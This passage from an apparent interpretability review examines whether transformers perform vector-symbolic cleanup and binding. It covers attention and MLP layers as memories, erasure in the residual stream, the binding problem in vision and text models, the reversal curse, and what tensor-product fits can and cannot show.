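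A stored pattern counts for more in this average if its address is close to the query, because the two then share more units. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, show that the number of shared units falls roughly exponentially with distance. For n-bit addresses, they convert the distance into a cosine:

distance ≈ (n/2)(1 − cosine)

Each pattern's weight is then roughly proportional to exp(β × cosine), the softmax weight. With 64 bits and β = 20, for example, each differing bit cuts the weight by almost half.

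The approximation requires queries and keys of length 1 and a value of β fitted to the distance d. Ordinary transformers don't meet the first condition exactly, because layer normalisation puts vectors on a similar scale but doesn't make their dot products equal to cosines. Bricken and Pehlevan looked at translation models that normalise queries and keys and learn β during training. The heads' β values were about 10 to 25, which covers values that would suit a sparse distributed memory designed for noisy queries or for a strong signal, although those reference values assume random patterns. For GPT-2 they had to infer β indirectly, and the results largely agreed.

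In the example with three vectors, even β = 10 would put 95% of the weight on a. But such concentrated attention doesn't guarantee a clean output from a trained head. Bricken and Pehlevan found many value vectors that receive little attention but are so long that they dominate the weighted sum.

Attention also leaves out the rounding step, which turns an average back into a valid vector of bits. Bricken and Pehlevan relate that step to the linear map and layer normalisation that follow attention, but these leave a rescaled blend instead of a valid vector of bits. They also point out that attention's patterns come from the current text and are temporary, whereas a sparse distributed memory keeps its patterns. They look to the MLP layers for a lasting store.

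### MLP layers as key-value memories

An MLP layer does have a list that is independent of the input. If kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i and vᵢ its output weights, then, leaving out biases,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x·kᵢ)vᵢ

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, point out that replacing a feed-forward layer's activation function f with softmax would turn the layer into a lookup over a fixed set of keys and values. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that produced the strongest response and asked language researchers to look for patterns. The researchers found at least one for every key, such as text that ends in *substitutes* or mentions a part-of relation.

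The keys are meaningful, but the layer doesn't use just one of them. Without softmax, the key-value pairs don't compete, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. Geva and colleagues also converted each value into a next-word prediction and compared it with the prediction of the whole layer. At every layer, in at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word didn't match the top word of any single value. The exceptions often involved common words such as *the* or very short inputs.

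An MLP layer therefore has the fixed list but returns a blend of values. Its purpose also differs from a cleanup memory's, because a value usually isn't a corrected copy of its key. For example, a key that responds to text ending in a time range may have a value that favours the word likely to come next. "Key-value memory" is a reasonable name for this, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) more cautiously describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the layer.

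### Choosing the next token

The clearest case of cleanup comes after the last layer. As Knittel and colleagues describe for GPT-2, the model takes the dot product of its final vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, usually a likely one, and looks up its vector in the embedding table to continue the text. This vector is free of any noise in the final vector.

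Choosing the next token meets both conditions for a cleanup memory, because the vocabulary is the same for every input and the result is always one valid entry. GPT-2 even uses the same matrix to score tokens and to embed them. The match with a VSA is imperfect, because the software may sample a token that didn't have the highest score, and it doesn't reject a vector that is far from every token.

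The restriction to tokens matters more, because a VSA interpreter can clean up any intermediate result before its next step, whereas a transformer runs through all its layers before it chooses a token. Choosing a token doesn't clean up a role, a binding ID or a half-finished calculation inside the network. Writing out intermediate steps could partly make up for this, since a model that writes *21* and then uses it in another calculation starts from an exact token, though possibly a wrong one. But attention can still reach the older, uncorrected vectors in the cache.

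### Cleaning up by erasing

Circuit researchers also use "cleanup" to describe a later part of a network removing what an earlier part added to the residual stream. The stream has a limited width, so removing information that is no longer needed could make room for more.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in a small four-layer transformer. They define erasure in three steps: one component writes a vector, later components read it, and another component then reads it and writes a negative copy. To measure how much of a written vector b remains in the stream a, they calculate

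projection ratio = (a·b) / (b·b)

The ratio is 1 when the vector is fully present and 0 when it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention reduced it to 0.12. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the vector. When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from the values that these six heads compute, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the removal depended on reading that output.

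This is strong evidence of erasure, though only for one head in one small model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar on a much larger scale. In five of seven model families, each layer in the first two-thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. The two layers' outputs had an average cosine of about −0.2. The pattern was absent at the start of training, and doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more strongly.

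The reversal was also selective. Patrawala and colleagues estimated how a layer responds to a small change in each direction of its input. Among the main directions written by the previous layer, many had a response close to −1, which cancels the change, while others had a response of about 0.5, which strengthens it. They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. At the digits *202* in *1,808,202*, for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". That would be closer to VSA cleanup, since the second layer would select a valid item. But they didn't test this explanation, and the measurements would also fit any other useful removal of information.

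Knittel and colleagues use "cleaning" in another sense, to mean reducing the current word's share of the stream. GPT-2 starts from the current word's embedding and predicts the next word by comparing the stream with the same set of word embeddings, so whatever remains of the current word favours predicting it again. The attention and MLP layers add constant vectors, called biases, which are nearly perpendicular to the word embeddings. Knittel and colleagues suggest that these biases reduce the current word's share, and that a large bias in the last attention layer is a final cleaning step.

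If such a bias is three times as long as the word vector and perpendicular to it, the cosine between their sum and the word vector is only 0.32. But the bias dilutes everything else in the stream as well. A vector perpendicular to every embedding adds nothing to any word's score, so it can't change which word scores highest at the final comparison. It could make later layers less sensitive to the current word, but that wouldn't erase the word or select a valid item.

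### Flat regions around activations

The remaining candidate has no obvious location in the network. If transformers correct errors as they go, small changes to an early activation should have little effect on later ones. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested this by mixing the activations of two prompts after the first layer:

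mixture = A + α(B − A)

They then measured how far the final activation moved as α went from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, it barely moved at first, jumped near the middle and then levelled off. In untrained models, it moved almost linearly with α, and the jump became sharper with training and model size. Gemma was an exception among the models they tried, although later work found flat regions in Gemma 2 9B.

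The final activation of a small Qwen2 model changed almost linearly between two similar prompts, one ending in *a cloud of mist* and the other in *a cloud of dust*. It would have jumped sharply if each activation moved to the nearer of two stored points. If the two prompts' activations belong to the same region, as Janiak and colleagues suggest, the model doesn't replace every activation in that region with a single vector.

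Flat regions don't necessarily mean that the network removes noise, either. Later layers might stretch the space between the two prompts, which would make the early changes look small by comparison. Distinguishing cleanup from stretching requires measuring whether the perturbation itself shrinks.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether the flat regions depend on the model's features. A network that corrects interference should respond to a real feature and suppress a mixture of features. They rotated early activations towards a concept direction, such as the average difference between sentences about *he* and *she*, and recorded the angle at which later activations changed sharply. They repeated this with mixtures of two concepts and summarised the results with an exponent p. At p = 2 the network treats mixtures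 and pure directions alike, and a higher p means it favours the pure directions more strongly.

The median p was 2.30 for concept directions, compared with about 2 for random ones, and the mean stayed above 2 in all six models. But the effect is small. Under Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's formula, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a perturbation 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone. This is about 5% larger at p = 2.3, against 41% if each feature had its own independent threshold. The researchers expect the true features to have a higher p, because in a toy model with known features, directions that were somewhat off gave similarly low values. They acknowledge that the flat regions could instead reflect general robustness, or a return to a continuous surface on which normal activations lie.

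The most direct evidence of a return comes from *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), which compared real activations with synthetic ones that had similar statistics. Many layers shortened the synthetic activations, which requires a layer to add a vector that points partly opposite its input, while real activations usually grew. As the synthetic activations passed through more layers, their growth became more like that of real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that synthetic activations built from sparse autoencoder features lacked the flat regions around real ones.

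Finlayson and colleagues describe activation space as a cluster of basins, regions that layers compress relative to their surroundings. Pairs of real activations usually had a zone of stretching between them, while synthetic pairs shared one basin. Moving activations from English text to the bottom of a basin for Chinese made Llama 3.1 8B produce a Chinese token 78% of the time on web text, compared with 75% for the best fixed shift. This connects the basins to the model's behaviour, but a basin for "Chinese" covers many different states. Finlayson and colleagues call the work largely exploratory and add that very similar activations may lie on a continuous surface.

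### Soft cleanup and how to test for it

Defenders of the VSA reading can reply that cleanup doesn't need a separate component or a visible list of items. Sparse distributed memory spreads each item over many units, and a network could similarly spread cleanup over its layers, with each layer removing a little noise. The residual stream also holds many items at once, so a blend of valid items may be the right input for the next layer. On this view, cleanup should correct each item and leave the blend intact.

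Some results fit this picture. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) reports that the questions *Who is Gandalf the Grey?* and *What is the significance of Mount Doom?* produce nearly the same state at layer 24 of Llama 3.1. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) describes a similar convergence of related prompts in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5, which disappeared when the researchers assigned the prompts to categories at random. But the Gandalf and Mount Doom questions have different answers, so the model must keep some difference between them. The part of the state that converges may represent their shared topic, which would support cleanup of that part at most.

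The reply is reasonable, but it makes "cleanup" hard to distinguish from other kinds of robustness unless noisy states return to a fixed set of points. An experimenter could test this by taking one item, such as *green*, in many sentences and finding the part of the activation that represents the colour. They would then add increasing amounts of noise to that part, or move it partway towards *blue*, and follow it through the later layers.

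| Explanation | What happens to the noise | *Green* in different sentences | A state halfway between *green* and *blue* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | It disappears | The colour part reaches the same point | It moves to one colour or the other |
| Return to a continuous surface | Only the part that leaves the surface disappears | The colour part can end at different points | It can stay in between |
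| General robustness | It can remain, but has little effect on the output | The colour part can end at different points | No particular prediction |

The experimenter would also have to stop attention from copying *green* again from elsewhere in the text. Finlayson and colleagues did this in some experiments by removing all the context except a start marker. Each layer also has its own weights, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) points out, so a forward pass doesn't apply the same update repeatedly. The experimenter would therefore need a separate list of fixed points for each layer, estimated from one set of sentences and tested on another.

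Looped language models, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, avoid that complication. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) shows that the states of one such model, Huginn, tend to approach fixed points. But Huginn receives the input again at every repetition, so the fixed point it approaches depends on the text. To count as cleanup, the part of the state that represents *green* would have to reach the same point whatever the rest of the text was.

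## Whether the binding problem of perception is the one transformers face

Researchers who study how language models pair entities with attributes often introduce the subject through the binding problem, an old question about how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object. Models that process images face this problem, but models that read text mostly don't, because their input is already divided into pieces. The comparison can therefore mislead by implying that a language model starts with loose features and has to group them into objects.

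### Features without a grouping

Von der Malsburg (1981) argued in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function* that several difficulties of the brain theory of the time arose because it could not express relations between active cells, such as that two of them represent parts of the same object. Suppose that a brain has separate cells for *green*, *blue*, *square* and *circle*. The same four cells are active whether a person sees a green square and a blue circle or a blue square and a green circle. A plain sum of vectors for the four features loses the pairing of colour and shape in the same way.

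Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) mention in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that von der Malsburg was thinking of variable binding, a notion from computer science, when he brought the word "binding" into neuroscience. AI researchers later took the word from neuroscience, although it had originally come from their own field.

Psychologists found evidence that people can lose the pairing too. *Feature binding, attention and object perception* (Treisman, 1998) describes the binding problem as how we select and integrate the separate features of objects in the correct combinations. In an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt (1982), people saw three coloured letters with black digits on either side, and had to name the digits before reporting the letters. They often made illusory conjunctions, which combine the colour of one letter with the identity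 of another. For example, they might report a red B and a green C as a green B and a red C.

Treisman and Schmidt concluded that people need attention to combine features correctly. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues instead that the two tasks together are too complex, so people make errors of all kinds. The researchers had adjusted the display time to make the task neither too easy nor too hard, and at that level mixing up letters is among the most obvious mistakes to make. As separate evidence, *The Role of Neural Mechanisms of Attention in Solving the Binding Problem* (Reynolds and Desimone, 1999) describes a patient, R.M., whose strokes had damaged brain areas that researchers associate with attention. He often mismatched the colours and identities of two letters even after looking at them for up to ten seconds.

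Reynolds and Desimone also explain why the brain would lose the pairing. Some cells in the visual areas V2 and V4 respond to an object's orientation whatever its colour, and others respond to its colour whatever its shape. If each cell covered only a tiny part of the visual field, this would matter little, because a colour and a shape at the same spot would normally belong to the same object. But a cell's receptive field, the region it responds to, grows from one stage of visual processing to the next. In the inferior temporal cortex it can include the whole centre of the visual field. Such a cell can signal that something is green without indicating which object is green. The number of wrong combinations also grows quickly with the number of objects. Five colours and five shapes can be paired in 120 ways, 119 of them wrong.

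Attention seems to help by narrowing what such a cell responds to. Reynolds and Desimone recorded from cells in V2 and V4 in monkeys while two stimuli lay in the same receptive field. When the monkey attended to a distant location, the cell's response was a weighted average of its responses to each stimulus alone. When the monkey attended to one of the stimuli, the cell responded almost as if the other were absent. Similarly, an attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average, which is close to a single item when one weight dominates. But the monkey attended to one place at a time, whereas a transformer's heads can select different items in parallel at every position.

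### Tags made of timing

Von der Malsburg proposed that the fine timing of cells' signals expresses the relations between them. Other neuroscientists developed this into the temporal binding hypothesis, in which cells that respond to parts of the same object fire within a few milliseconds of one another. A cell's firing rate then shows how well the stimulus suits it, and the timing of its spikes tags it as a member of a group. Binding IDs are similar in that they also mark a pair with matching tags.

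Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, argue against the temporal hypothesis, and their objections are a useful check on binding IDs. One objection is that spikes in the cortex coincide too often by chance for a coincidence to mean much. A cortical cell receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it emits, so nearly every spike coincides with others. Coincidences would be informative if inputs were few. A cell with ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second, would receive four spikes within 5 milliseconds by chance only about once a second. This objection has little force against binding IDs in a transformer, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions rarely coincide, although a model can confuse IDs that lie close together.

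Another objection concerns how the tags are read. A cell that responds only when certain inputs coincide is hard to distinguish from a "cardinal" cell dedicated to one combination of features. Synchrony was supposed to make cardinal cells unnecessary, because the brain doesn't have enough cells for all the combinations. A transformer can read tags more flexibly, since a dot product can compare a query with any key, and one head can match many different tags.

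Shadlen and Movshon point out that synchrony could explain how the brain signals a grouping but not how it works out the grouping. The same objection applies to transformers, because finding matching tags at *Alice* and *France* doesn't explain how the model determined that they belong together. Counting explains this well when a prompt lists one person and one country after another. But Zhou found that models count facts rather than names when two people share a fact, so the model must have parsed the sentence before assigning the tag.

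Researchers still haven't agreed on the exact neural mechanisms of binding, according to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Shadlen and Movshon considered the experimental evidence for temporal binding largely indirect. Anyone who says that a transformer solves binding "as the brain does" is therefore comparing it with a mechanism that is not yet established.

### From vision to text

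Neuroscientists don't agree on how many binding problems there are. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* recounts a widely cited list that separates perceptual from cognitive binding. Perceptual binding includes joining information across visual space, features and brain areas. Cognitive binding includes linking the sight of an apple to the knowledge that one can eat it. *The necessity of connection structures in neural models of variable binding* describes Feldman's division into coordination, the subjective unity of perception, visual feature binding and variable binding, which he illustrates with the binding of words in a sentence's structure.

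Some researchers doubt that vision has a binding problem, because many visual cells respond to combinations of features. *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* replies that people sometimes perceive the wrong combinations of colour and movement, so some version of the problem must exist.

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber extended the binding problem to artificial neural networks in 2020. Li and colleagues cite them for the argument that such networks lack a way to group features dynamically and flexibly. Huang and colleagues cite them for the point that a network that has learned about animals, body parts and motion separately needs binding to understand a flying penguin. In 2023, Feng and Steinhardt applied the term to text, using prompts about people and the countries they live in. Their task is closest to what Feldman calls variable binding, but calling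 it binding encourages readers to compare it with vision.

The biggest difference between perception and a language model's task is the input. A language model receives text already divided into ordered tokens, each with its own vector. In *the square is green and the circle is blue*, the word *green* has its own vector and position, and the grammar indicates that it describes the square. The model doesn't start with one signal for all the colours and another for all the shapes.

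The model still has to do some grouping, such as joining the pieces of a long name into one item. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, count this joining as perceptual binding and cite numerous studies in which language models learned it without trouble. Grammar can also group several words into one participant, as with *Alice and Bob*.

Matching across positions is the larger task. To say where Bob lives, the model must find the one vector among many that holds Bob's country. Shadlen and Movshon draw a related distinction in vision. They expect joining parts across space to be harder than binding a colour to an orientation at a single location, which should have a fairly simple solution because the brain's maps of the visual field already give every feature a spatial tag. They also restate the binding problem as how higher-level cells determine which of their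 many inputs to process further. This version applies to a language model, because an attention head has to select among earlier tokens, though "retrieval" would describe the selection more clearly.

The original problem returns when one vector has to represent several objects. A vector that summarises a whole sentence or image resembles a cell with a large receptive field, because the features of different objects can mix in it. In a language model, later tokens can usually attend to the original words instead of the summary, but many image models pass only the summary to the next step.

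### How much binding a summary contains

Huang and colleagues measured what such a summary loses. They studied vision transformers, which split an image into a grid of square patches and treat each patch as a token. An extra token collects information about the whole image.

They define binding as information about which objects are present. Suppose that a scene can contain 8 colours and 8 shapes, and therefore 64 kinds of object. The feature code F records which of the 16 features appear somewhere in the image, and the object code O records which of the 64 objects do. If Z is the model's representation, then

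binding information = I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before one sees Z, in bits, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Some of this information comes from knowing the features alone, because an image without any red can't contain a red square. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculate

binding information beyond features = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

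Each test image contained 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes, combined into 18 of the 36 possible objects and placed at random. The uncertainty about which objects were present was 39.9 bits. Of these, 7.0 bits came from which colours and shapes appeared, and the other 32.9 from how they were paired.

The researchers estimated the remaining uncertainty by training probes to predict the objects. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the true uncertainty, except by chance on a finite test set, so a weak probe underestimates how much information is there. They compared linear probes with quadratic ones, which can multiply pairs of entries, and with a four-layer neural network. For the patches, they used a probe that selects patches by attention, then applies a quadratic readout. The table gives the results for DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels.

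| Tokens | Probe | Share of binding information found | Share found beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | Linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | Quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | Neural network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | Attention with quadratic readout | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token thus seems to lose about half of the binding information while the patches keep nearly all of it, as one would expect if the perceptual problem comes from pooling. The 92.2% shows less about the model than it may seem to, because Huang and colleagues prove that no layer can contain more binding information than the image, which contains all of it. The model puts that information into a form that a simple probe can read. The attention probe almost always selected a patch on the object in question, so the separate patch vectors had already kept the objects apart,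 as separate token vectors do in text. The model must still have done some processing, since one patch can show an object's colour but often only part of its shape.

The figure of 0.8% for the linear probe also depends on how much feature information is subtracted. The researchers subtracted the 5.4 bits that a *quadratic* probe had found. Subtracting the 2.6 bits that a linear probe had found would instead leave 3.1 bits, or about 9%. This is still far below the 37.9% for the quadratic probe, so the main result stands.

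The difference between the linear and quadratic probes is the most relevant result for a VSA interpretation. Suppose the summary token were a tensor product representation, a sum of one colour-shape product for each object. There are only 64 possible products, and DINOv2-Large's vectors have 1,024 entries, so each product could have its own independent direction, and a linear probe could detect every object. The same would be true if the model had a single feature for each colour-shape combination, not composed of colour and shape features. The linear probe's poor result is therefore evidence against both codes, at least for most of the binding information in this token.

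Huang and colleagues also tried a quadratic probe that reuses its weights, so that the probes for *red square* and *red circle* have the same "red" part. If x is the summary token, the score for a red square is essentially

(U_red x) · (V_square x)

This probe had a sixth of the parameters, and its loss was only 2.4 bits higher. The probe does the multiplication, so the token itself need not contain any colour-shape products, although the researchers describe the token as a conjunctive encoding of objects.

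A code based on location would give this result. The token might have one subspace that records where red things are and another that records where squares are. A dot product of the two would show whether any location appears in both, whereas a linear probe could only add them. Huang and colleagues don't propose this code or test for it. If the token used it, the token would bind colours and shapes to locations, but not to each other. An experimenter could test for the code by moving one object and checking whether the parts of the token that the red and square probes read change together.

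Binding information is lost on several sets of images. In further tests, Huang and colleagues combined the summary token with the average of the patches. On CLEVR, which consists of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, DINOv2-Large kept 45.0% of the binding information beyond features when objects hid each other most, and 58.7% when they hid each other least. On photographs with labelled objects, three models kept between 40% and 47%. Raising the input resolution of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share it kept on coloured shapes from 47.7% to 56.4%.

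These measurements show what a probe can decode. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use that information, or may be unable to access it.

### Which patches belong together

The task in the previous experiments was to pair colours with shapes. Li and colleagues studied the other half of the perceptual problem, grouping the parts of an object. A vision transformer's patches follow a fixed grid, so a deer may cover dozens of patches, two deer may appear in the same patch, and the input doesn't mark which patches belong to the same animal.

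Li and colleagues trained a probe to decide whether two patch vectors from the same image represent the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. A quadratic probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 84.2% on a model trained on labelled photographs and 82.9% on CLIP. It reached only 76.3% on a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The four models have similar architectures, so the training objective probably matters more than the architecture.

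The researchers take the poor performance of linear probes as a sign that the model represents sameness in quadratic form. This inference is weaker here than for the summary token. Their linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If patches of one object score 1 and those of another score 3, pairs from the same object total 2 or 6, while mixed pairs total 4. No single threshold can separate 4 from both 2 and 6. The probe would fail however the model encoded the objects, because telling whether two patches belong to the same object requires comparing them.

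Li and colleagues, following Feng and Steinhardt, assume that each patch vector is the sum of a content part and a binding part. To isolate the binding part, they gave the model an image of four identical red cars and subtracted the vectors of matching patches. The differences between cars formed three clearly separate clusters. The cars differ only in position, so the clusters may represent only position. The researchers count differences due to position as part of the binding signal, and suggest that the network uses position to tell similar objects apart, then discards it in later layers. In another image, the middle layers distinguished individual red cars, while later layers increasingly represented them as the same object.

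Li and colleagues also shuffled the estimated binding parts among an image's patches. A standard measure of how well one can outline individual objects from the vectors fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. Replacing each patch's binding part with the average for its object raised the measure to 37.0%. This suggests that the signal is useful, though shuffling also moves anything else in the same subspace. They say they haven't established a causal link between object binding and task performance.

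Early twentieth-century Gestalt psychologists proposed that people group things that are similar, close together or joined by a continuous line. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether seven vision transformers use continuity to group image patches. They used images of two identical blobs, so that similarity couldn't reveal which patches belonged to which blob. In control images, they rotated the patches or shuffled their positions to break the outlines. Probes regularly did better on the intact images, but were still far above chance on the controls. Continuity therefore helps, alongside other cues such as proximity, though some of the difference may arise because the probes were trained on intact images.

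Tartaglini and Lepori then looked for attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours, and compared the attention it received with the attention to a rotated copy. They found heads, mostly in the first four layers, whose attention peaked when the edge lined up. Largely the same heads responded to open curves and natural objects, with an average correlation of 0.66 between datasets. Replacing the outputs of the five most sensitive heads with their averages often lowered the probes' performance more on intact images than on scrambled ones. The researchers show the layers where this difference was largest, so the typical effect is smaller.

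"The binding problem" is the right name for what these vision models face. Shadlen and Movshon ask how the brain decides which elements belong to one object, and the continuity heads partly explain how a network does so. A language model has no close counterpart to an edge that runs from one patch into the next.

### Mistakes with several objects

Vision-language models make errors that look like illusory conjunctions. Huang and colleagues report that Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked such a model to describe scenes containing sets of three objects that share features. For example, a red square, a red circle and a blue circle could lead the model to report a blue square. The descriptions became less accurate as the number of these sets in a scene increased. Counting, visual search and analogy tasks showed similar trends.

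Huang and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment with a grid of abstract patterns. When the experimenters asked about one cell, the model described a triangle with an X inside, which combined elements of that cell and the one next to it. The model made far fewer such errors when it received each cell as a separate image.

Pooling doesn't fully explain these errors, because vision-language models usually receive all the patch tokens, where the binding information should still be available. If their image encoders keep as much of it as DINOv2-Large does, the errors must arise later, when the model retrieves information from the patches. Separate images may help by making the right patches easier to address. The problem would then be more like confusing two people in a long list than like pooling in a cell with a large receptive field.

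The rival account of illusory conjunctions could also apply to models. When a task is hard, a model may make many kinds of mistakes, and some will combine features of two objects by chance. Suppose a scene contains 6 of 8 possible colours and the model gives an object the wrong one. Of the 7 wrong colours, 5 are elsewhere in the scene, so a random choice among them would look like a binding error 71% of the time. An experimenter would have to find a clearly higher rate to show that the model mismatches features.

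### The reversal curse

Wang and Sun extend the term "binding" furthest, applying it to the reversal curse, in which language models fail to learn a fact in both directions. A model trained on *Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone* often can't say who Mary Stone's husband is. They attribute this to a failure of "conceptual binding", the integration of long-term knowledge, which they distinguish from perceptual binding.

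They propose two causes. The first is inconsistency. The model represents Tom Smith in its lower layers when it reads about him, but in its upper layers when it has to name him as an answer. If these two representations are largely unrelated, what the model learns using one doesn't affect the other.

The second is entanglement, which arises when two entities have similar names. Let a and b be the vectors for two entities, computed by the same MLP output weights from hidden activations α and β. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the loss with respect to a and b, one training step of size η changes a by

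Δa = −η‖α‖² g_a − η(α·β) g_b

The last term is a correction meant for b, and it grows with the overlap between α and β. A VSA user would call this crosstalk. The step adds −η(g_a ⊗ α + g_b ⊗ β) to the weights. This is a sum of two tensor products with α and β as roles, and the crosstalk arises because the roles aren't perpendicular.

Wang and Sun first gave every entity a single learned vector instead of a name. Ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the right answer always came first. When each entity instead had a two-part name, and ten entities shared each part, accuracy was 0%.

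Wang and Sun then trained the model to predict an entity's internal vector rather than its name, which encourages the two representations to agree. This made reversal possible, but performance fell in deeper models and when more entities shared a name part. Adding a memory layer that stores different names separately improved performance considerably. The results of both changes support the proposed causes in this artificial setting. They acknowledge that they tailored their designs to this task and that the designs depend on knowing in advance where the entity vectors are.

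The experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, but they don't show that it is the binding problem of perception. In an illusory conjunction, all the features are available but are combined wrongly, whereas in the reversal curse, the model has learned the right pair but can use it in only one direction. Solving one problem also evidently doesn't solve the other, because large language models have shown the reversal curse even though models such as LLaMA 30B pair people with countries in a short prompt almost without error.

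The VSA vocabulary describes the reversal curse more precisely. If a designer stores the couple as tom ∘ mary, unbinding with either name returns the other. Nothing guarantees this for the facts in a trained transformer's weights, so the transformer lacks an inverse for a stored association. Wang and Sun's term for the first cause, "inconsistency", is also clear on its own.

"Binding problem" therefore now refers to several different problems. In the work on patches it means grouping, and for summary tokens it means keeping features paired in a shared vector. In prompts about people and countries it means finding the right earlier token, and in the reversal curse it means connecting two representations of the same person. Wang and Sun's own paper also uses "variable binding" for another operation, in which a network looks up the number that a phrase such as *Tom's age* stands for. Evidence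 about one of these doesn't transfer to the others without further argument. For example, the loss of binding information in DINOv2's summary token is no reason to expect a language model to confuse Alice's country with Bob's while it can still attend to both.

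## What a good fit or a successful intervention shows

Most of the evidence for VSA-like structure in trained models comes from formulas that fit hidden states closely and from edits that change a model's answers as intended. How strongly such a result supports a claim about binding depends on which other codes or mechanisms would also produce it, and several would produce hidden states that the tensor product formula fits closely.

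### What the tensor product formula can imitate

McCoy and colleagues and Zhang and McCoy fit hidden states with the formula W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. One can rewrite it without a tensor product, which neither paper does. Suppose a role vector r has m entries, r[1] to r[m]. The columns of W then fall into m blocks, W₁ to Wₘ, one for each entry of r, and

W(f ⊗ r) = (r[1]W₁ + r[2]W₂ + … + r[m]Wₘ) f

The sum in brackets is a matrix that depends only on the role. For a sentence with a subject, a verb and an object, the fitted state is therefore

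h ≈ M_subject f₁ + M_verb f₂ + M_object f₃ + b

If the role vectors are linearly independent, these matrices can take any values. For example, if each role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each role's matrix is one block of W.

The formula thus applies one free matrix per role to the filler. The VSA called MBAT has the same form, so a good fit supports Knittel and colleagues' role matrices as much as it supports Smolensky's outer product. An MBAT designer chooses invertible matrices, but the fit does not require this, so a role's matrix could discard most of the filler.

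Plain addition is a special case of the formula. Append a 1 to every filler vector and every role vector. The outer product of the longer vectors contains f ⊗ r, but it also contains f and r on their own. If W ignores the f ⊗ r part, what remains is

Af + Br

for some matrices A and B. Feng and Steinhardt's additive tags have this form, with the country as filler and the binding ID as role. The tensor product formula would fit them perfectly even though nothing multiplies the country by the ID.

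Addition can't explain every good fit, because adding several pairs into one vector loses track of which items were paired. If a decoder can distinguish *cats chase dogs* from *dogs chase cats* using a single vector, that vector must encode the pairing in some other way. But this argument doesn't apply when each vector holds only one pair, as in McCoy and colleagues' ordinary letter transformers. Those networks start by adding a position vector to each letter vector, and the formula would fit equally well if the encoder's output were still a sum of this kind.

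As McCoy and colleagues explain, the formula can also imitate atomic features if the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many entries as there are roles. The table compares these numbers for several fits.

| Fit | Entries in a filler vector | Entries in a role vector | Room for an unrelated vector for every pair? |
|---|---|---|---|
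| McCoy and colleagues, lists of letters | 20, for 26 letters | 20, for 21 roles | Not quite |
| McCoy and colleagues, lists of nouns | 300, for 300 nouns | 100, for 12 roles | Yes |
| McCoy and colleagues, simple sentences | 100, for 96 words | 100, for 3 roles | Yes |
| Zhang and McCoy, digit sequences | 64, for 20 digits and a few markers | 64, for 9 roles | Yes |
| Zhang and McCoy, sentences | 128 or 256, for 82 words | 4, for 3 roles | Yes |
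| Lee and colleagues, Othello boards | 2, for 3 possible contents | 52, for 64 squares | No |

Even "not quite" is generous to the atomic code. If the pairs in the letter lists had random vectors, 20 entries for 26 letters would reproduce roughly three quarters of their variance.

In Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment, the filler vectors had 128 entries and the role vectors had 4, so W had 512 columns. A list of atomic features would need only 159 vectors, one for each filler-role pair that occurs in the sentences, so the formula is not the more compact description here. The near-perfect agreement with ordinary patching does not favour the formula either, because subtracting an atomic feature for "actor as subject" and adding one for "linguist as subject" would give the same change.

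### Fits that separate the codes

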